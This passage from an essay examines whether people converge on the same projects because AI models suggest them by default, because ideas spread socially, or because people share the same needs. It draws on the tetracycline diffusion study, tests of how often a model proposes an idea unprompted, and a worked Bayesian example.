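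Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, gives the example of pupils at one school who get similar results. They may be responding to each other's performance, or they may have similar family backgrounds or the same teachers. He calls the last two "correlated effects". Of the four explanations for convergence, only social spread involves people responding to each other. Common need is like having similar backgrounds, while a shared default or a new capability is like having the same teacher. Ruling out social spread would not show that the models were responsible, because common need could still explain the convergence.

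It also matters who belongs to the group. A group's average comes from its members' behaviour, so a researcher who is free to choose the group can always claim that its members follow the average, and no behavioural data can disprove it. "People who build with AI" is defined loosely enough to allow this.

Evidence other than data on behaviour can help. An early version of *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) lists experiments that assign people to groups at random, and people's own accounts of why they acted as they did.

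### Doctors and a new antibiotic

A study from the 1950s shows how easily a shared influence can look like copying. James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel examined how doctors in four small Illinois cities began to prescribe tetracycline, a new antibiotic. The case, described in their book *Medical Innovation*, became a standard example of people adopting something new because their colleagues had.

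In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) pointed out that the analysis had left out marketing. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week. It also sent sales representatives to visit doctors and advertised heavily in medical journals.

Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalyzed the records of 121 of the doctors, 105 of whom had prescribed the drug within 17 months. They estimated how a doctor's chance of first prescribing it in a given month depended on how many of the doctor's contacts already had. They measured this influence in four ways. When they ignored marketing, all four showed a significant effect, and the odds of starting were two to three times as high for doctors with the most exposure as for those with none. When they controlled for the amount of advertising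 in three medical journals, none of the four effects was significant.

That result alone doesn't show that the doctors ignored each other. The advertising measure was the same for every doctor and rose over the same months as the number of prescribers, so the effect of advertising is hard to separate statistically from the influence of other doctors. Comparing doctors within the same month is more convincing, because they all faced the same advertising. In Van den Bulte and Lilien's analysis and two earlier ones, doctors with more prescribing contacts were not significantly more likely to start prescribing than other doctors in the same month.

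The doctors' own accounts are more mixed. Of the 87 who described their sources of information, 52% had first heard of the drug from a sales representative and only 10% from a colleague. But 28% named a colleague as the last source they had heard from before prescribing it, and 5% named a representative. Similarly, a model could suggest a project that someone starts only after seeing a friend's working version.

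Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, studied a newer drug and found, after allowing for marketing, that doctors did influence each other. That drug treated a chronic and potentially fatal infection, and doctors couldn't quickly see whether it was working, whereas tetracycline resembled drugs they already used and showed results quickly. The contrast suggests that people rely on each other more when they can't easily judge something for themselves.

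### What each explanation predicts

If people share an idea because models suggest it by default, users of those models should come up with it whether or not they have seen posts about it, and people who don't use models should rarely come up with it. The number of new cases should jump when a model that suggests the idea comes out, and may fall if its successor suggests something else.

A new model capability also produces a jump in similar projects, but in that case people already wanted the thing. There should be evidence of this from before the release, such as abandoned attempts or forum requests. People who don't use models should still want it but mostly fail to build it. Users of another company's model should start to succeed when that model becomes good enough.

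If an idea spreads socially, matches should depend on whether people have come across it, and hardly at all on which model they use. Common need would instead produce matches wherever people face the same problem. Van den Bulte and Lilien quote the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up umbrellas when a shower begins, because they are responding to the rain and not to each other.

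| Explanation | Timing | Users of different models | People who don't use models | People who saw no posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared default | Jump when a model starts suggesting the idea | Rates differ, unless the models share the default | Rarely have the idea | Have it as often as others |
| New capability | Jump when a model can do it, after earlier wishes or failed attempts | Only users of good enough models succeed | Want it but seldom manage it | Succeed as often as others |
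| Social spread | Rise after posts and talks | Little difference | Have the idea if they saw the posts | Rarely have the idea |
| Common need | Rise when the problem appears | Little difference | Have the idea if they have the problem | Have it as often as others |

These comparisons work only if the groups are otherwise alike. People who don't use coding agents have no need to give one a memory, so they would lack that idea even if common need explained it completely. Several explanations can also apply to the same project. A post may lead people to ask a model a question, and they may then build what the model suggests by default.

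### Counting how often a model proposes the idea

The most direct test for a shared default is to ask the model again in fresh sessions and measure the idea's unprompted rate, the share of sessions in which the model proposes the idea without the user mentioning it. The tester needs the exact wording of the user's original open question and the version of the model that answered it. The instructions and tools should also be the same, because a model that can search the web may find ideas it would not otherwise propose. Before reading any answers, the tester should write down what will count as the same idea.

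If the idea appears in 12 of 100 sessions, the true rate is probably between about 7% and 20% (a 95% confidence interval). If a thousand people asked the same question, about 120 would get the idea.

If the idea never appears, the true rate may still be above zero. With a rate of p, the chance of seeing no hits in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

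p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 sessions without a hit, p is 2.95%, so the rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, so a tester would need about 30,000 sessions without a hit to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A hundred sessions are enough to find a strong default, but they can't rule out the model as the source of a match between strangers, because even a very rare suggestion reaches many people if a million ask.

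Deciding what counts as a hit takes judgment. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found that texts with original ideas don't necessarily contain unusual sequences of words, so testers should compare ideas rather than wording. Answers that list several ideas also complicate the count. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, 132 of the 750 answers offered several, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in such lists. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across all the answers, but 1.9 across those that gave only one. Testers should therefore record both how often an idea appears anywhere in an answer and how often it comes first.

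When a conversation about a project continues for many turns, repeating only the first question misses ideas that the model tends to propose later. Replaying the user's follow-up messages would catch some of them, but those messages contain more of the user's own thinking.

A high unprompted rate shows that the model would often give other people the idea, but they might also have thought of it without a model. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, therefore compare models with people who do the same task unaided. They define crowding as the average similarity between two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculate

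diversity ratio = (1 − model crowding) / (1 − human crowding)

A ratio below 1 means the model's answers are more alike than people's. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all scored below 1 on short stories, marketing slogans and uses for everyday objects.

Azad and Baten then use the gap between model and human crowding to estimate how often users will duplicate each other. With a gap of 0.1 and 20 other users, their formula gives an 86% chance (1 − e^(−20 × 0.1)) of at least one duplicate beyond those people would produce anyway. The formula makes sense if crowding means the share of pairs with the same idea, as it does in one of their measures for the everyday objects, but it doesn't work for their main measure, which uses embeddings. An average similarity of 0.7 instead of 0.6 doesn't mean that one more pair in ten has the same idea. For a project, it is simpler to count how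 many unaided people propose it. Unaided people are now hard to recruit online, but forum posts from before ChatGPT could be a rough substitute.

### Comparing models, languages and dates

A tester can also ask other companies' models the same question. If the idea appears in only one model's answers, but users of all the models come up with it equally often, that model's default answer can't explain most of the cases. If the idea appears in every model's answers, users could have got it from any of them.

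Two models can favour the same general direction but choose different projects. For *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) reduced 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring ideas. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 300 times each in separate calls, to pick three ideas that would together make a novel and feasible research project. Allowing for partial overlap, Claude's 300 picks were only as varied as 56.5 completely different ones. Both models favoured research on interpreting what happens inside a language model, but of all the distinct combinations they chose, only about 5% were common to both.

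That 5% is still far more than chance would produce, since there are over 3.3 million possible combinations and two random sets of 300 would almost never share one. It doesn't measure how often two users would match, because a combination that both models chose many times counts only once. But it does show that far fewer users of the two models would have the same project under a strict definition of a match than under a loose one, by which many would.

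Another easy check is to ask the question in a different language, since coding agents chose different tools when the language changed. If the model no longer suggests the idea, the idea came partly from what the model associates with the original language. If the model still suggests it, the reason could be either a strong default or a common need.

Dates help separate the effect of a model from the effect of posts. A jump just after a release suggests the model is responsible, while a gradual spread suggests people are learning from each other. But both signs can mislead. The number of people who have adopted something new often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and researchers have often taken this as evidence of copying. Van den Bulte and Lilien point out that the same curve can appear without any contact between people. If a price falls steadily,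 a few people can afford the product early, most can afford it around the middle, and a few have to wait. Steadily improving models could produce the same curve in the number of people who manage to build something.

A jump after a release is ambiguous because the release also prompts many posts about what to do with the new model. Use of the model and the number of posts then rise together, as Lederle's advertising and the number of prescribers did. The two effects are easier to separate when some people get access later than others. If two groups read the same posts but only one has the new model, a change only in the group with the model is good evidence that the model caused it.

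A researcher can check whether a person had seen posts about an idea by comparing the date of the saved conversation with the dates of the posts and, with permission, looking through the person's browsing history. Asking people directly is less reliable, because they often forget whether an idea came from a model and may forget posts too. The doctors' answers are a good reason to ask separately where people first came across an idea and what they heard last before starting.

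### How the tests can mislead

If someone tests last year's question on this year's model, the model may suggest an idea only because its training data includes the projects that the test is meant to explain. Artiles and colleagues avoided a similar problem when they tested whether their method could predict research. They built it entirely from papers published before 2025, then ranked 1.14 million combinations of ideas by how well the ideas fitted together. The top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. But the method mostly predicted that researchers would repeat existing combinations. Only 29 of the 762 had never appeared in an earlier paper, little more than twice as many as expected by chance.

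Patent lawyers have to think about dates too, because an invention must not have been obvious when the inventor applied for the patent. The law blog Internet and Technology Law considers whether an archived model from before that date could show that the invention was obvious. epi Information, a journal for European patent attorneys, notes that anyone can download an openly available model and run it later. It also distinguishes a model's release date from its training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. Companies may withdraw models they offer only online, so users who want to know how often such a model suggests an idea unprompted may have to measure this while the model is still available.

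The user's wording may also contain the idea already. Someone who asks what else a CarPlay dongle could run has already thought of replacing its software. As with specified and delegated choices in code, the tester has to separate what the user said from what the model added. One way is to remove a detail from the prompt and repeat the test. If the share of responses containing the idea falls from 40% to 1%, that detail accounted for most of the idea's appearances.

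Finally, people notice projects that match and overlook those that don't. The Poisson model predicts some matches even among people who never influence each other. Someone who hears about 50 friends' projects, each with a 1% chance of matching their own, has about a 40% chance of at least one match (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To avoid this bias, researchers should decide whom to ask before they hear about any projects, and record every project, whether or not it matches.

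### An example with invented numbers

Suppose Ruth has built a camera that identifies which neighbourhood cat is in her garden. A friend who uses the same model has built one too, and Ruth wants to know whether her idea came from the model.

Among people like Ruth, 30% of projects start with a model's suggestion, 30% with something they saw or heard elsewhere, and 40% with their own needs and interests. The model suggests a cat camera 12 times in 100 fresh sessions. Cat cameras make up 5% of the projects Ruth hears about from friends or sees in her feeds, and 1% of the projects people think of unaided.

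Bayes' rule multiplies each source's share of projects by the chance that the source leads to a cat camera, then divides each product by the sum of the products, which here is 5.5%.

| Source of the idea | Share of projects | Chance of a cat camera | Product | Probability, given a cat camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's suggestion | 30% | 12% | 3.6% | 65% |
| Posts and friends | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 27% |
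| Own need or interest | 40% | 1% | 0.4% | 7% |

(A new capability has no row because it is not a source of ideas. It makes them easier to carry out.)

The model is probably the source, with a probability of 65%, but this depends on the other rows too. If Ruth can show that she saw no posts about cat cameras and that nobody mentioned one to her, the second row no longer applies and the probability rises to 90%. If her street is full of cats and 10% of people there would think of the camera unaided, the probability falls to 40%.

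Ruth would learn little from finding no hits in 100 sessions. The true rate could still be 3%, which would make the probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 1.5 + 0.4), or 32%, slightly higher than the 30% she started with. If she found no hits in 1,000 sessions, the rate would be at most about 0.3% and the probability at most about 4.5%.

These figures describe only Ruth. If her friend's figures are the same and neither influenced the other, the chance that both got the idea from the model is 0.655 × 0.655, or 43%. So the model can be the most likely source for each of them even though it probably isn't the source for both. For real projects, the shares in the first column are the hardest to fill in, because nobody has measured them.

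### The CarPlay and HTML cases

Ronacher already owned a few CarPlay adapters and wanted to run his own software on a dongle before he asked the models, so the interest was his own. The models suggested CatPlay, but we can't tell from one conversation how often they would suggest it to other people.

A tester could send his opening message to the same versions of Fable and Sol, through the same coding agent, and count how often CatPlay appears. For his acquaintance, who wanted to connect his AI agent to his car, the tester should instead count how often the models mention modifying CarPlay devices at all. If both rates were high, shared suggestions would be a good explanation for the two men arriving at the same hobby. If the second rate were low, something in the acquaintance's own messages, or luck, would be more likely.

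Nobody can run these tests yet. Ronacher's post doesn't include the prompts, the saved sessions or their exact dates, and it doesn't name the models his acquaintance used. It is also unclear whether any of the models searched the web. If they did, repeating the question now could produce more mentions of CatPlay just because Ronacher wrote about it. To judge how surprising the match was, he would also have to list the other people he had talked to about their projects. A survey asking CarPlay hobbyists when they joined and how they had heard of the hobby could add evidence about non-users.

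Even if both men are right about what the models told them, that may not explain the coincidence. Two people who like to tinker and want more from their cars may not have needed much encouragement.

For HTML reports, the tester should ask different versions of Claude for a report without naming a format. The versions should date from before Lucas Meijer's talk in April 2026, from May, when Thariq Shihipar's article appeared, and from September. If Claude often chose HTML before the talk, that would suggest HTML was the model's default. If the rate rose only when Claude Code's artifacts feature was on, that would suggest the product caused the rise, rather than the extra training Ronacher suspected.

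Business customers got that feature before individual subscribers, but both groups could read the same posts, which allows another comparison. If the share of reports in HTML rose among business customers in June but not among individuals, the feature would be the likely cause. The comparison should use the change in each group's share, because the two groups may have had different habits before the release. Anthropic has not published these figures.

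Shihipar's article resembles Lederle's mailings more than it resembles conversations between doctors, because someone at the company that makes the product recommended a use for it to a large audience at once. HTML reports, like tetracycline, are also quick to try and easy to judge, so readers hardly needed a colleague to convince them. The idea still spread socially, since people got it from a post, but a study that only mapped who talks to whom would miss this.

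### What "original" can mean

Even with all these data, people could disagree about whether an idea was original. *CLIN* (2026), a paper on evaluating short Persian literary texts, uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between what is new to a whole culture and what is new to one person or system. Running CatPlay on a dongle was new to Ronacher, but somebody else had already written CatPlay.

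An idea could be called original if a model would be unlikely to produce it. *CLIN* uses a text's improbability under a language model to measure how rare it is in the language at large. *Evaluating Generative Patent Language Models* (2022) raised the possibility that low probability could indicate that a patent's invention was not obvious. The unprompted rate applies the same approach to ideas instead of wording. But nonsense is also improbable, and a model may leave out an idea because it is bad.

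Artiles and colleagues try to deal with this by looking for combinations of ideas that fit together well but that few researchers are in a position to propose. One 2025 paper, which a reviewer had called novel, ranked 1,489th among the 1.14 million combinations when they considered only how well the ideas fitted together. It ranked first when they also favoured combinations that few researchers were likely to think of. That is a single favourable example, and three of the team have ties to a company that sells research-discovery tools. Still, their definition is better than rarity alone, because it requires the idea to make sense.

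Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, asks what happens to patents if the ordinary skilled person, the law's standard for what is obvious, has access to generative AI. Whether every invention would then be obvious should depend on what the person has to ask the model. A model may produce an invention when someone describes exactly the right problem, yet never propose it when asked what to invent. In that case the person contributed by finding the problem, and the unprompted rate for the open question would be low even though the model could supply the solution.

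"Original" can also mean "not copied". A person who thinks of a cat camera without having seen one has not copied anybody, even if many already exist. This definition is harder to apply when the idea comes from a model, because the model may have learned it from earlier work that the user has never seen.

In a third sense, originality is about what a person does with an idea. Ronacher, for example, rejected the models' other suggestions and kept going despite the wrong chip. Someone else could take the same suggestion and end up with a different project, or give up. An unprompted rate can't measure these differences. A record of which options a person rejected, what they changed and why would be better evidence, though someone who takes the first suggestion and lets an agent build it will have little to record.

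An idea can be a model's default and still be someone's own. Models learn from what people write, so many of their defaults are ideas people often have. Someone who compares time to a river may never have asked a model. A high unprompted rate therefore doesn't prove that a person got the idea from a model, and it would be unfair to accuse them on that basis.

This objection is right about honesty and credit, but convergence is still a concern. If a hundred people honestly think of the same camera, there will still be a hundred of those cameras. The models add to the convergence only if fewer people would have built one without them, which researchers can't tell without the comparison with unaided people. The unprompted rate is useful before the work begins to someone who mainly wants to make something unusual, even if they are certain the idea is their own. If the model proposes it in 12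 of 100 sessions, other people are probably already building it.
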